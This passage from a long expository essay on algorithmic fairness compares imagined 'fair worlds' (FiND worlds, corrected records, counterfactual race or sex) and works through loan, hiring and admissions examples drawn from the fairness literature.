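which is smallest at r = 0.5. The fair distribution thus gives everyone 0.5, the same as the best counterfactually fair predictor. If group 1 made up nine tenths of the borrowers, the closest common rate would instead be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, which is above the bank's threshold of 0.55. Whether anyone gets a loan would then depend on the relative size of the groups. Closeness to the data is a reasonable way to preserve information, but in this example it gives the majority's circumstances more weight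 in defining the fair world, and that has no obvious moral justification.

Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker prefer to remove every path, mainly for legal reasons. Many laws, including the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, forbid discrimination based on a protected attribute. The researchers argue that this makes it irrelevant which path the effect takes.

However, a world that removes all indirect effects of the protected attribute can be stricter than EU or US law. EU law permits some proportionate rules that disadvantage a group. In the United States, business necessity is a consideration under the disparate impact doctrine. According to *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024), this may allow a decision-maker to use proxies for a protected attribute if it cannot achieve high enough utility without them.

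However, if every path is removed, the user does not have to decide which of A's effects are acceptable or estimate them separately. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, from the Alan Turing Institute, describes the choice of allowable paths as subjective and warns that observational data often cannot identify the effect along a single path. One reason is that unmeasured factors may influence both a variable on the path and the outcome. If the causal graph is wrong, an unfair model may pass a path-specific assessment with no sign of the mistake. The FiND world still requires a causal graph to determine which features to change.

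Earlier versions of *What Is Fairness?* (2022) removed every effect of the protected attribute on the outcome. Leininger and colleagues report that later versions also define an adjusted FiND world for cases where people judge certain paths admissible. They use the stricter definition themselves and treat every dependence between the protected attribute and the outcome as unjust. They acknowledge that other researchers recognize resolving variables, which are features that a decision may use even though the protected attribute affects them. Which features qualify depends on the case, and they write that this question is "not easily answered".

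### Choice of occupation

Occupation is a natural test case because many people think lenders should be allowed to consider an applicant's job even if men and women tend to choose different ones. Suppose there are two groups of 100 borrowers. Group 1 has 70 salaried employees and 30 freelancers, and group 2 has 40 salaried employees and 60 freelancers. In group 1, 80 percent of salaried employees and 40 percent of freelancers repay their loans. Members of group 2 earn less for the same work, which lowers their repayment rate by 10 percentage points in both kinds of job.

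Group membership therefore affects repayment along two paths, one through occupation and one through pay within an occupation. Taking group 1 as the reference, the imagined worlds have these repayment rates, with people listed by their actual occupation:

| Group and world | Salaried | Freelance | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, actual world | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Group 2, actual world | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
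| Group 2, unequal pay removed | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Group 2, both paths removed | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

If only the pay path is removed, borrowers in the same job are equally likely to repay, regardless of group. Group 2 still repays less often overall because more of its members are freelancers. A bank with a threshold of 0.55 lends to all salaried applicants and no freelancers, so it makes 70 loans in group 1 and 40 in group 2.

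If both paths are removed, group 2 must have the same mix of occupations as group 1, so 30 of its 60 freelancers become salaried in the imagined world. Half of the 60 then repay at a rate of 0.8 and half at 0.4, an average of 0.6. If the bank cannot tell which freelancers would have been salaried, it gives all 60 a score of 0.6 and lends to them, but refuses group 1's freelancers, who score 0.4. If it could identify those 30, it would lend to 70 people in each group.

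The fair result depends on why group 2 has fewer salaried workers. If employers turned its members away from salaried jobs, a bank that refuses them loans because they freelance adds to the harm. Keeping the occupation path then makes the imagined world too much like the actual one. If members of group 2 had the same opportunities but more of them preferred freelance work, removing the path treats them as if they held jobs they chose not to take. It also puts group 1's freelancers at a disadvantage, although they made the same choice and have the same risk of default. Removing every path would be justified if differences in base rates came entirely from historical discrimination and biases in data collection, an assumption that Leininger and colleagues state.

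Real occupational differences rarely fit either description neatly. Employers may discourage some applicants, schools may steer girls away from certain subjects, and some people would choose the same work in any society. A causal graph usually represents all these influences as a single arrow from gender to occupation, so a modeler has to keep or remove the effects of exclusion and free choice together. Adding variables for school advice or job offers could separate them, but lenders seldom have such data.

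One way to handle the disagreement is to remove every path first and then examine the paths separately. *Privilege Scores* (Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues, 2025) defines a person's privilege score as their predicted probability in the actual world minus their predicted probability in the FiND world. In its fictional example, a bank rejects Amina's mortgage application because its model gives her a 0.3 probability of repaying. Her estimated probability in a world without the effects of gender is 0.97, so her score is −0.67, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.9 to −0.55.

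The researchers then divide the score into contributions. Amina's gender may have affected whether she took a degree in science or engineering and whether she had a leadership role at work. The method estimates how much her prediction under the bank's current model would change if each of these features took its FiND-world value. The rest of the score is the difference between that model's prediction and the prediction of a model trained for the FiND world, both using her adjusted features.

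In the example, the remainder is also significantly negative, which suggests that gender affects Amina's prediction in ways that her degree and job do not explain. If the bank replies that her low score comes from her career, she can therefore challenge the decision even if she accepts that career path is a valid reason to expect a higher risk of default. If only the career contributions had been negative, her case would rest on whether gender norms had unfairly shaped her choices.

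The remainder includes interactions between the different effects of gender, and effects through any path that the graph omits, so it doesn't measure direct discrimination alone. A bank could dispute it by naming another legitimate difference that the model left out, such as how long Amina has been in her job, though she could answer that gender affected that too.

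## A world recorded without distortion

A world that corrects only the record leaves Amina's career as it is, whereas a FiND world gives her a different one. Any difference between groups that remains in the corrected record is real. How much injustice remains depends on what the record is supposed to measure.

### Construct, observed and decision spaces

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes a decision in terms of three spaces. The construct space contains the true values of the qualities the decision should be based on. The observed space contains the measurements that stand in for those qualities, and the decision space contains the results. Suppose a university wants to admit applicants with grit, or perseverance toward a goal. Nobody can observe grit directly, so the university relies on a questionnaire. Grit belongs to the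 construct space, the questionnaire score to the observed space, and the offer of a place to the decision space.

Each space has a measure of distance between its members. Two applicants are close in construct space if they really are alike for the purpose of the task. Friedler and colleagues call a procedure fair if people within a small distance ε in construct space receive decisions within a small distance ε′. The definition does not constrain how people who are far apart are treated. Taken strictly, it rules out yes-or-no decisions when applicants vary continuously, because some applicants just above the cutoff will be almost identical to some just below it. A graded result, such as predicted college performance, avoids this problem.

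### Two worldviews

Since the construct space is unobservable, a decision-maker has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues set out two such assumptions, which they call worldviews. "What you see is what you get" holds that measurement roughly preserves the distances between people. "We're all equal" holds that all groups have nearly the same distribution in construct space. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, give simpler, exact versions. With T for the true outcome and Y for the recorded one, they are:

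What you see is what you get: T = Y

We're all equal: T is independent of A

The bank's file shows repayment rates of 0.6 and 0.4. If what you see is what you get, those are the true rates. If we're all equal, the true rates are the same and the whole gap comes from the recording. Yeom and Tschantz allow for possibilities in between by treating a share α of the recorded gap as real. If α is one half, the true rates differ by 0.1. The true gap could even be in the opposite direction. Binns (2020) imagines a group that looks less qualified in the record but is actually more qualified, in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*.

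Friedler and colleagues define structural bias as measurement that distorts the distances between groups more than the distances within them. They cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college entrance exam, work differently for African-American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of those students' ability. Structural bias does not imply that we're all equal, because a test could exaggerate a real gap.

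### Why data cannot settle the choice

The data contain the recorded value Y but not the true value T. A gap of 0.2 in Y fits a true gap of 0.2 and a true gap of zero equally well, and more data recorded in the same way would only measure the gap in Y more precisely. Historical bias (injustice in the world itself) is just as hard to tell apart from measurement bias (bad recording). In experiments, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) finds that the two leave very similar patterns in the observable statistics.

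A different kind of evidence can make one worldview more plausible. The bank could audit a sample of the loans its staff wrote off and find that many borrowers later paid in full. But an audit is another measurement, and the bank would have to assume it was accurate for both groups.

The choice also depends partly on values. Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups do differ but the decision should treat them as if they did not, because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control. They use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same.

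Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, object that this merges people's innate potential with the abilities they have developed. They add a potential space before the construct space, and use the term "life's bias" for everything that turns equal potential into unequal ability, such as the quality of schools or parents' connections. "We're all equal" then splits into two claims, one about potential and one about present ability, and a person can accept either, both or neither.

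The split distinguishes the two explanations for the bank's file. If staff misrecorded repaid loans, the groups' actual repayment was equal. If employers underpaid group 2, the groups are equal only in underlying ability, and a perfect record of repayment would still show 0.6 and 0.4.

### Methods that suit each worldview

Friedler and colleagues describe an individual fairness mechanism as one that gives similar decisions to people who are close in observed space. Under the "what you see is what you get" assumption, those people are also close in construct space, up to a small error, so the mechanism is fair. If structural bias distorts the measurements, the mechanism carries that distortion into its decisions.

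A group fairness mechanism instead gives every group nearly the same distribution of decisions. If the groups are alike in construct space, as the "we're all equal" assumption holds, they stay alike in decision space, and the procedure does not discriminate between them. If they differ in construct space, some members of the better-qualified group lose out to less qualified members of the other.

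Yeom and Tschantz obtain a similar pairing for the group metrics. They say that a model amplifies disparity if the gap in its predictions is larger than the true gap:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2)| > |P(T = 1 | A = 1) − P(T = 1 | A = 2)|

Under the assumption that "we're all equal," the right-hand side is zero, so only a model that satisfies demographic parity avoids amplification. Under the assumption that "what you see is what you get," equalized odds is enough to prevent it, and a perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds.

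Choosing the wrong worldview causes problems in either direction. If the true repayment rates are 0.6 and 0.4 but the bank insists on demographic parity, Yeom and Tschantz's bound limits its accuracy, averaged over the two groups, to 1 − 0.2/2 = 0.9, even if it knows exactly who will repay. If the true rates are equal but the bank trusts its file, a model that perfectly reproduces the file satisfies equalized odds, but its predicted repayment rates still differ by 0.2 between the groups.

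Binns argues that the link between worldviews and types of method is looser than this suggests. A college that believes we're all equal can build that belief into an individual measure, for example by treating an SAT score of 1500 from an applicant in a disadvantaged group as equivalent to 1600 from an applicant in another group. Someone who objects to the adjusted scores is disputing the college's belief about the test. Calibration, on the other hand, is a group metric that accepts recorded differences as they are.

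### The Fair World Framework

Favier and colleagues develop these ideas into the Fair World Framework. It assumes an unseen fair world with a probability distribution P, and a biasing process that turns P into the distribution of the data, P_D. The aim is to learn a model from P_D that is accurate under P. Favier and Calders (2024) describe this in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* as a change in the definition of fairness, from satisfying a constraint to being accurate under P.

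A modeler who uses the framework has to assume which kind of equality holds in the fair world and how the bias entered the data. Favier and colleagues study two kinds of equality:

Statistical parity: Y is independent of A

"We're all equal": Y is independent of A given X

The name "we're all equal" can mislead because it is used for two different conditions. Friedler and colleagues use it to mean that the groups as a whole are alike, which is closer to statistical parity. Favier and colleagues use it for a condition on people with the same features, for which "equality given features" is a clearer name. Under their condition, a man and a woman with the same degree have the same chance of a positive outcome, but men as a whole may do better if more of them have higher degrees.

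They also model two ways in which bias can enter. In label bias, the people and their features stay the same but some labels change. Let u be the probability that a true positive keeps its positive label, and v the probability that a true negative receives one. For a person with features x in group a:

P_D(Y = 1 | x, a) = u P(Y = 1 | x, a) + v P(Y = 0 | x, a)

The values of u and v may differ between groups but are the same for everyone within a group. In the distorted loan file, v = 0 for both groups. Group 1 has u = 1, while group 2 has u = 2/3 because staff recorded a third of its repaid loans as defaults.

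In selection bias, every label is correct but some people are missing. Let k₁ be the probability that a true positive enters the file and k₀ the probability that a true negative does, again allowing different values for each group. The odds of a positive outcome, meaning its probability divided by the probability of a negative one, then change by a constant factor:

odds in the file = (k₁ / k₀) × odds in the fair world

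Neither model covers errors in the features. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which expresses biases as small probabilistic programs, treats these errors as a separate case, in which the recorded features are noisy and biased stand-ins for the true ones.

### Testing a fair world against a file

Although the fair world is out of sight, a file can rule out some combinations of equality and bias. Favier and colleagues show this with an invented dataset of 100 people, which gives each person's sex, highest degree and a positive or negative label:

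| Highest degree | Men with a positive label | Women with a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |
| All | 45 of 63 (5/7) | 10 of 37 |

Suppose that men and women have the same base rate in the fair world, that label bias produced the difference in their recorded rates, and that a true positive is more likely than a true negative to receive a positive label. The recorded rate for each degree is a weighted average of u and v, so it lies between them.

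For men, the recorded rate is 0 for bachelor's degrees and 1 for doctorates. This forces v = 0 and u = 1, so no man's label changed and the fair base rate equals the recorded base rate, 5/7.

For women, the bachelor's rate again forces v = 0, but the highest recorded rate is 2/3, so u can be anything from 2/3 to 1. The women's recorded rate of 10/37 equals u times their fair base rate. Their fair base rate therefore lies between 10/37 (if u = 1) and 15/37 (if u = 2/3).

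The fair base rate would have to be 5/7 (about 0.71) and also between 0.27 and 0.41, which is impossible. Equal base rates and label bias therefore cannot together explain this file.

The argument works because label bias puts a limit on certainty. If staff changed many labels in a group at random, no type of person in that group could have a recorded rate of exactly 0 or 1. (The assumption about u and v is needed. Without it, the file could come from a world where someone had reversed every man's label, giving men a fair base rate of 2/7, which falls within the women's range.)

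The calculation treats the proportions in a small sample as exact probabilities, so Favier and colleagues call the combination improbable rather than impossible for real data. The conclusion is fairly robust here. With the other numbers unchanged, the men's range would reach the women's only if more than half of men with bachelor's degrees had positive labels, and none of the ten in the file does. Real datasets have many more features, and the extreme probabilities the test depends on are much harder to estimate.

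At each degree level, the women's recorded positive rate is exactly two thirds of the men's. This fits label bias combined with equality given features, if someone recorded a third of the women's positives as negatives. Correcting those labels raises the women's base rate to 15/37, still far below the men's 5/7, because fewer of the women in the file have higher degrees. Whether the corrected world is fair depends on the reason for that difference in degrees.

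Selection bias can also make equal base rates consistent with the data. If the men's data are complete, the women's data fit the same base rate of 5/7 as long as women with negative outcomes were 6.75 times as likely as women with positive outcomes to enter the dataset. Favier and colleagues prove that some pattern of selection can reconcile equal base rates with any dataset, so data alone cannot rule out the two together. Judging whether a ratio of 6.75 is plausible requires knowing how the data were collected.

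### When many fair worlds fit

A dataset that passes the test usually fits more than one fair world. Favier and colleagues' second dataset has 90 men and 90 women, with 30 of each sex at each degree level. Men's recorded rates are 1/3 for bachelor's degrees and 2/3 for both higher degrees. Women's are 1/3 for bachelor's and master's degrees and 2/3 for doctorates. Under label bias, the fair base rate can be anywhere from 1/3 to 5/6 for men and from 1/6 to 2/3 for women, so any common base rate from 1/3 to 2/3 fits.

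The same person can have different fair probabilities in these worlds. If the base rate is 2/3, a woman with a bachelor's degree has a fair probability of 1/2. If it is 1/3, her fair probability is at most 1/5. An employer who interviews everyone with a probability of at least 0.4 would interview her only in the first world, and the data give no reason to prefer either world.

The bank's file is even less informative because its only feature is group membership. No extreme recorded rates limit u and v, so every base rate between 0 and 1 passes the test. Richer features narrow the range, particularly when some people's outcomes are almost certain, but information about the bias itself helps more. If the bank knew that its staff had never recorded a default as a repayment and had recorded a third of group 2's repayments as defaults, it could calculate the fair rate directly by dividing the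 recorded repayment rate of 0.4 by 2/3, which gives 0.6.

### Parity on a sample with missing people

If the fair world has equal base rates, requiring equal average predictions in the data works under label bias but can fail under selection bias.

Suppose two groups, each of 1,000 people, take a test, and half of each group scores high. In both groups, 80 percent of high scorers and 20 percent of low scorers are positives, so each group has 500 positives. The fair model gives high scorers 0.8 and low scorers 0.2, regardless of group.

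Now drop half of group 2's positives from the file at random. This removes 200 high scorers but only 50 low scorers, because most positives are high scorers. The remaining 750 people consist of 300 high scorers and 450 low scorers, so only 40 percent of them scored high. The fair model has not changed, but its average prediction for group 2's sample is now:

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44

For group 1 it is still 0.50. The correct model therefore violates demographic parity on this file, and a method that forces the gap to zero moves away from the correct model.

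Ignoring the bias is worse, because it produces a gap of 0.17 between the groups when the correct gap on this sample is 0.06. Among group 2's remaining members, 200 of 300 high scorers and 50 of 450 low scorers are positives, so ordinary training gives high scorers about 0.67 and low scorers about 0.11, for a group average of 0.33. Forcing parity removes the whole gap, including the 0.06 that should remain.

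The overshoot affects individuals. An employer that hires high scorers accepts 40 percent of group 2's sample and 50 percent of group 1's. To equalize the rates, it could hire 75 of group 2's low scorers, each with a 20 percent chance of being a positive, or reject 100 of group 1's high scorers, each with an 80 percent chance. Neither change would make the employer's decisions more accurate in the fair world.

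Label bias does not cause this problem because it does not change the features. If someone had relabeled half of group 2's positives as negatives instead of dropping them, half of the group would still be high scorers, and the fair model would average 0.50 in both groups.

Favier and colleagues prove in general that the fair model's average on the sample falls below a group's true base rate if the group's positives are less likely than its negatives to enter the data, and rises above it if they are more likely. The only exception is a group in which the features do not help predict the outcome. This explains why parity-seeking methods had trouble with selection bias in simulations.

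Parity should therefore hold in the population that the fair world describes, which may differ from the population in the dataset. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) uses the term "reference population" for the population in which one would ideally measure a metric. For a lender that has repayment data only on the applicants it approved, the reference population might be everyone who applied.

If the employer knew what was missing, it could recover the fair scores. For Group 2's high scorers, the recorded odds of a positive label are 200 to 100, or 2. Positives were half as likely as negatives to be recorded, so the fair odds are twice that, or 4, and the fair probability is 0.8. Reweighing, which weights rows until group and label are independent, assumes a particular case of this kind of selection bias.

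The same file also fits a different fair world. Suppose that group 2's data are complete and that group 1 has lost half of its negatives. Restoring them gives group 1 a base rate of 1/3, with positives making up 67 percent of high scorers and 11 percent of low scorers, exactly as in group 2. The groups are identical to each other in both worlds, but a high scorer's chance of being positive is 0.8 in one world and 0.67 in the other. Knowing that the groups share a base rate is therefore not enough to determine that rate.

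### Separate cutoffs and the order within a group

In both of Favier and colleagues' bias models, correcting a group's scores raises or lowers them without changing their order within the group, as long as the labels are not reversed. Using the corrected scores is then equivalent to giving each group its own cutoff on the original scores.

Favier and Calders illustrate this with an imaginary prediction of who will get a PhD. Equal numbers of people speak one, two and three languages. In the fair world, their probabilities of getting a PhD are 1, 2 and 4 percent respectively if they are nonreligious, and 1, 3 and 3 percent if they are religious. Prejudice in universities lowers the recorded figures for religious people to 0, 1 and 2 percent. Among people who speak two languages, a 2 percent cutoff on the recorded figures accepts those who are nonreligious and rejects those who are religious,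 although the fair probability is 2 percent for the first group and 3 percent for the second. Lowering the cutoff for religious people to 1 percent restores the decisions that a 2 percent cutoff would give in the fair world.

The example also shows that equal base rates do not guarantee equal decisions. Both groups average about 2.3 percent in the fair world, but a cutoff of 4 percent would select a third of nonreligious people and no religious people. These decisions violate demographic parity even though the predictions are accurate.

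Favier and Calders prove that several common assumptions in group fairness imply that bias never reverses the order of two people in the same group. One is that any decision that fits the recorded data better within a group is also better in the fair world. If these assumptions hold, finding the best model reduces to finding the best cutoffs, so more elaborate methods are unnecessary. Yet they cite experiments by Goethals and colleagues in which many fairness methods reordered people within groups, often for no apparent reason.

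Fairness sometimes requires changing the order in which a model ranks people. Favier and Calders imagine a hiring model that favors men and infers sex from the wording of a CV. A man who writes about himself as "he" gets a higher score than an equally qualified man who writes "I", because the model more easily identifies him as a man. Changing the cutoff for men cannot correct this, because any cutoff that admits the second man also admits the first. The employer would have to work out which men the model had failed to identify as men. A bias model that depends only on sex and the true label cannot provide this information, because both are the same for the two men.

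## Whether the imagined world is well defined

An imagined world may be poorly defined as well as impossible to observe. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to another group, and several critics argue that the world this describes is not well defined. Some of their objections also apply to imagined worlds where everyone stays in their own group.

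### The world in which Bob is white

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) describes a black defendant called Bob. A judge or an algorithm has rated him likely to reoffend, based on where he has lived, what jobs he has held and what crimes the police have arrested him for. Would he have received the same rating had he been white? Being white could mean that Bob has white parents, that his parents themselves had white parents, or that the change happened further back. White parents might have raised him in the same mostly black neighborhood or in a mostly white one. Anthis and Veitch do not try to settle which of these worlds is right.

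Whether a tool counts as fair can depend on which imagined world we choose. Suppose a tool labels anyone with three or more arrests high-risk, and Bob has five. The police patrol his neighborhood heavily, so a white man who grew up there might have four arrests, while one who grew up in a white neighborhood might have one. The tool counts as fair if we imagine a white Bob growing up in the same neighborhood, because his label stays the same, but not if we imagine him growing up in the white one, because his label changes.

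Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that similarity to the actual world is too vague a criterion for choosing the imagined one. The philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker proposed this criterion for counterfactuals in general. Kasirzadeh and Smart cite a standard example, "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust." This sounds true, but a world where the button failed would resemble ours more than a world after a nuclear holocaust would. In Bob's case, the most similar white man has the same address, jobs and arrests, so choosing him would hold constant the effects of race that counterfactual fairness is meant to trace.

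A structural causal model requires no judgment of overall similarity because its equations determine what changes with race, but the result can depend on which variables the modeler includes. Suppose the graph includes the race of Bob's parents, which affects both his race and where they raise him. An intervention on Bob's race replaces only the equation for his race, so his parents stay black and he grows up in the same neighborhood. If the modeler leaves out the parents and draws an arrow from Bob's race to his neighborhood, the same intervention moves him to a different neighborhood. Both graphs can fit the same records of race and address. Anthis and Veitch's results assume that nothing causes both the protected attribute and the other features, which excludes the graph with the parents.

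*Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) distinguishes two questions that are easy to confuse here. Suppose a student skipped a revision class and failed the exam. We can ask whether the student would have passed if forced to attend, or whether they would have passed if we had observed them attending. In the second case, we can infer other differences, since a student who chooses to attend may also study more at home. Similarly, observing that Bob was white would suggest that his parents were white, whereas intervening on his race would not change his parents.

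The natural reply is to specify the change. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) argues that the difficulty with race is often that there are too many possible interventions, rather than none. Naming one removes the ambiguity, but the researcher must still show that it is relevant to discrimination. If race were biological, for instance, changing a fetus's genes would be a definite intervention on race. But it would be a poor test of whether an employer discriminated last week, because someone who had lived their whole life as a member of another race might never have applied for the job.

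### Whether race and sex can vary on their own

Stating the change precisely does not help if race or sex cannot change by itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that it cannot:

1. Each arrow in a structural causal model represents a separate mechanism, which one can change without affecting the others. This property is called modularity.
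2. A model with arrows from sex to career goals and choice of subject therefore treats sex as something that exists apart from them and would stay the same if they changed.
3. As a social category, however, sex partly consists of such patterns. Part of being a woman in our society is belonging to a group that people do not associate with mathematics.
4. Changing the patterns therefore changes the category itself, and may change its other effects.
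5. A modular causal model therefore cannot isolate the effect of sex alone.

The third premise is the most contentious, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann introduce it with religion. Attending Mass and believing in the resurrection of Christ are part of what Catholicism is, rather than effects of being Catholic. A cause comes before its effect, as when a rock breaks a window, whereas a constitutive relation, such as the one between a water molecule and its atoms, holds at a single moment. A water molecule that loses a hydrogen atom is no longer water. A modular model of religion would imply that all Catholics could replace Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a temple without changing what "Catholic" means or any of its other effects.

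To extend this to sex and race, they imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The decision is irrational and unkind, but it does not seem wrong in the way sex discrimination is. They attribute the difference to attached earlobes having no wider social meaning. If society began steering people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would become discrimination in the familiar sense. They therefore argue that the patterns a causal graph shows as effects of sex are what make sex a category worth protecting.

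The earlobe case supports a weaker conclusion than the third premise requires. It shows that the wrongness of a decision depends on wider social patterns, but those patterns could make discrimination based on a trait especially harmful even if they were effects of that trait. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann leave a full defense of the view that sex and race are socially constructed to other work.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues against using counterfactual causal reasoning in court. The title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy puts on white makeup to find out how New York treats a white man. Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a "thick" ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like chivalry or piety. On this view, an act is discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in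 a morally objectionable way. Judging whether an act is discriminatory therefore requires an account of what the category is and a theory of what treatment is fair given that account.

One of Kohler-Hausmann's examples is a New York case about robbery stings, in which Kohler-Hausmann submitted an expert report. None of the 95 defendants in 18 such cases was white, but the judge refused to order the government to disclose how agents chose their targets. One reason was that the defendants could not identify a white person with a comparable record who had told an informant about robbing drug dealers but whom the agents had not targeted. Kohler-Hausmann argues that courts that demand such close matches are deciding which differences between racial groups may excuse unequal treatment, without acknowledging that this is a moral decision.

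Kasirzadeh and Smart reach a similar conclusion by elimination. Skeptics hold that races do not exist, which leaves nothing to vary. Constructivists hold that race is a product of history and power, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that race in this sense can be varied apart from the struggle against injustice that gives the concept its purpose. The remaining view is that race is a biological attribute. Such an attribute would be easy to vary, but they reject this view as scientifically outdated. They dismiss the constructivist option too quickly. The rank of manager exists only because of how a firm is organized, yet a particular clerk might have been a manager while the firm stayed the same. Counterfactual fairness likewise changes one person's race and leaves society as it is.

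Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, accept that race is socially constructed but deny that this rules out causal models. They argue that the problem comes from putting race and its constituents side by side in a single model. They instead use two models at different levels of detail, which they illustrate with a bird trained to peck at anything red. The detailed model contains shades such as crimson, scarlet and cyan, and the simpler one contains only red and blue. A function called an alignment maps crimson and scarlet to red and cyan to blue. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if it is causally consistent, meaning that changing the shade and then translating the result into the simpler model gives the same answer as translating first and then changing the color.

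Nobody can turn a crimson object blue while keeping it crimson, but its color can still cause the bird to peck. Similarly, one cannot change a person's race without changing some of the features that constitute it, but race can still cause worse treatment. This answers the modularity objection convincingly. However, causal consistency is a demanding condition, and Bob's case fails it because "white" covers both a white man from his neighborhood and a white man from elsewhere, and the tool labels only one of them high-risk. Mossé and colleagues allow for approximate consistency when the different versions of a change have nearly the same effect. When the effects differ more than that, someone must decide which comparison matters, and Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that this is a normative judgment.

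### Varying perceived race

Another reply is to vary only what a decision-maker believes about a person's race. In one experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names that sounded either black or white. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks. This comparison doesn't require imagining an applicant living a different life. The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin generalize the idea by treating the decision-maker's perception of race as an event that occurs at a particular moment, so that everything settled before then can stay the same.

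Weinberger prefers to say that such studies manipulate a signal for race. The name on the résumé matters because employers treat it as information about the applicant. This description fits the experiment better because the result is evidence of discrimination whether one person or a committee read the résumé.

The reply covers less than counterfactual fairness does. Weinberger points out that an employer's perception of a candidate's race today cannot explain the candidate's existing qualifications. If earlier discrimination kept someone out of a training course, changing the name on their résumé does not give them that training. Greiner and Rubin's approach deliberately leaves such earlier events out of the comparison, whereas counterfactual fairness counts them as effects of race. The difference is especially large for algorithms, because a model that uses neither names nor race gives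 the same score whatever name is on the file. It therefore passes a résumé test however strongly past discrimination has shaped its other inputs.

Even within a single encounter, changing only the perception of race is difficult, because matching two people's files on one fact can make that fact more surprising for one person than for the other. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) imagine a prosecutor reading the files of a black and a white arrestee, neither of whom has any previous arrests. If the prosecutor believes that black people face a higher lifetime risk of arrest, the clean record is more surprising for the black arrestee. If the police arrested both people in Brownsville, a low-income and largely black part of Brooklyn, the prosecutor may be surprised that the white arrestee was there.

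Suppose a study then finds that prosecutors charge black arrestees less often than white arrestees with the same number of previous arrests. Whether this is discrimination against white people depends on whether prosecutors may take unequal policing into account when they read an arrest record, which cannot be determined from the experiment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not dispute that résumé studies can provide evidence of discrimination. The callback gap is a real effect of changing names, but calling it discrimination also requires the premise that employers should treat those résumés alike, which few would reject.

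### Two models that fit the same data

Even if everyone agrees on what it means to change a person's group, data may not determine what would happen to that person. Take the employer's test from earlier, on which one group loses five points. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, with a mean of 70 in the unpenalized group (A = 0) and 65 in the penalized group (A = 1). Let U be a background factor that is independent of A and has a mean of 70. Here are two models of the recorded score X:

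Same order: X = U − 5A

Reversed order: X = U if A = 0, and X = 135 − U if A = 1

Because U is symmetric around 70, U − 5 and 135 − U have the same distribution, so the two models give the same distribution of scores in each group. They also predict the same results for every experiment on these variables. Assigning people to groups at random would produce the same score distributions under both models, and setting someone's score directly would not change their group under either. Nobody takes the test as a member of both groups, so nobody can observe the pair of scores that would distinguish the models.

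However, the two models give different counterfactual scores for an individual. An applicant from the penalized group who scores 70 would have scored 75 in the other group according to the same-order model, but 65 according to the reversed-order model, where U is 65. The rule that adds five points to the penalized group's scores before applying the cutoff of 72 hires this applicant. It is counterfactually fair in the same-order model but not in the reversed-order model, where it would have rejected the applicant had they been in the other group.

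It is hard to believe that the best performers in one group would have been the worst in the other, but there are many possibilities in between. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, gives a general version in which each person has one potential score for each group, and ρ is the correlation between the two. For the applicant who scored 70, the expected score in the other group is 70 + 5ρ:

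| ρ | Expected score in the other group | Chance of scoring at least 72 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same order) | 75 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 72.5 | 52% |
| 0 | 70 | 42% |
| −1 (reversed order) | 65 | 0% |

The adjusted rule hires the same share of each group for any value of ρ, so it always satisfies demographic parity. But it is counterfactually fair only when ρ is 1. Silva wrote the paper to correct a published claim that the two criteria are equivalent.

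Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, favors more work on reporting a range of answers. For this applicant, the full range is 0 to 100 percent, which is uninformative. If the employer can defend the assumption that ρ is at least 0.5, the range narrows to between 52 and 100 percent. Park and colleagues point out that standard structural causal models do not leave this assumption open, because they require the actual and imagined worlds to share every background factor. Their framework lets the modeler choose any degree of sharing, from complete independence to full synchronization. This makes the assumption explicit, but the modeler still has to justify it with something outside the data.

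### Choices nobody made

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised a related problem in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992), an essay about reparations for land taken from indigenous peoples. One proposal is to give the owners' descendants what they would have had if nobody had taken the land. But the owners might have kept it for their children, or sold it at a fair price to a buyer who later lost it at poker. Waldron doubts that there is any fact about how people would have used a freedom they never had. Even a good prediction that the owners would have sold the land would lack the authority of a real sale, which binds the seller because the seller agreed to it.

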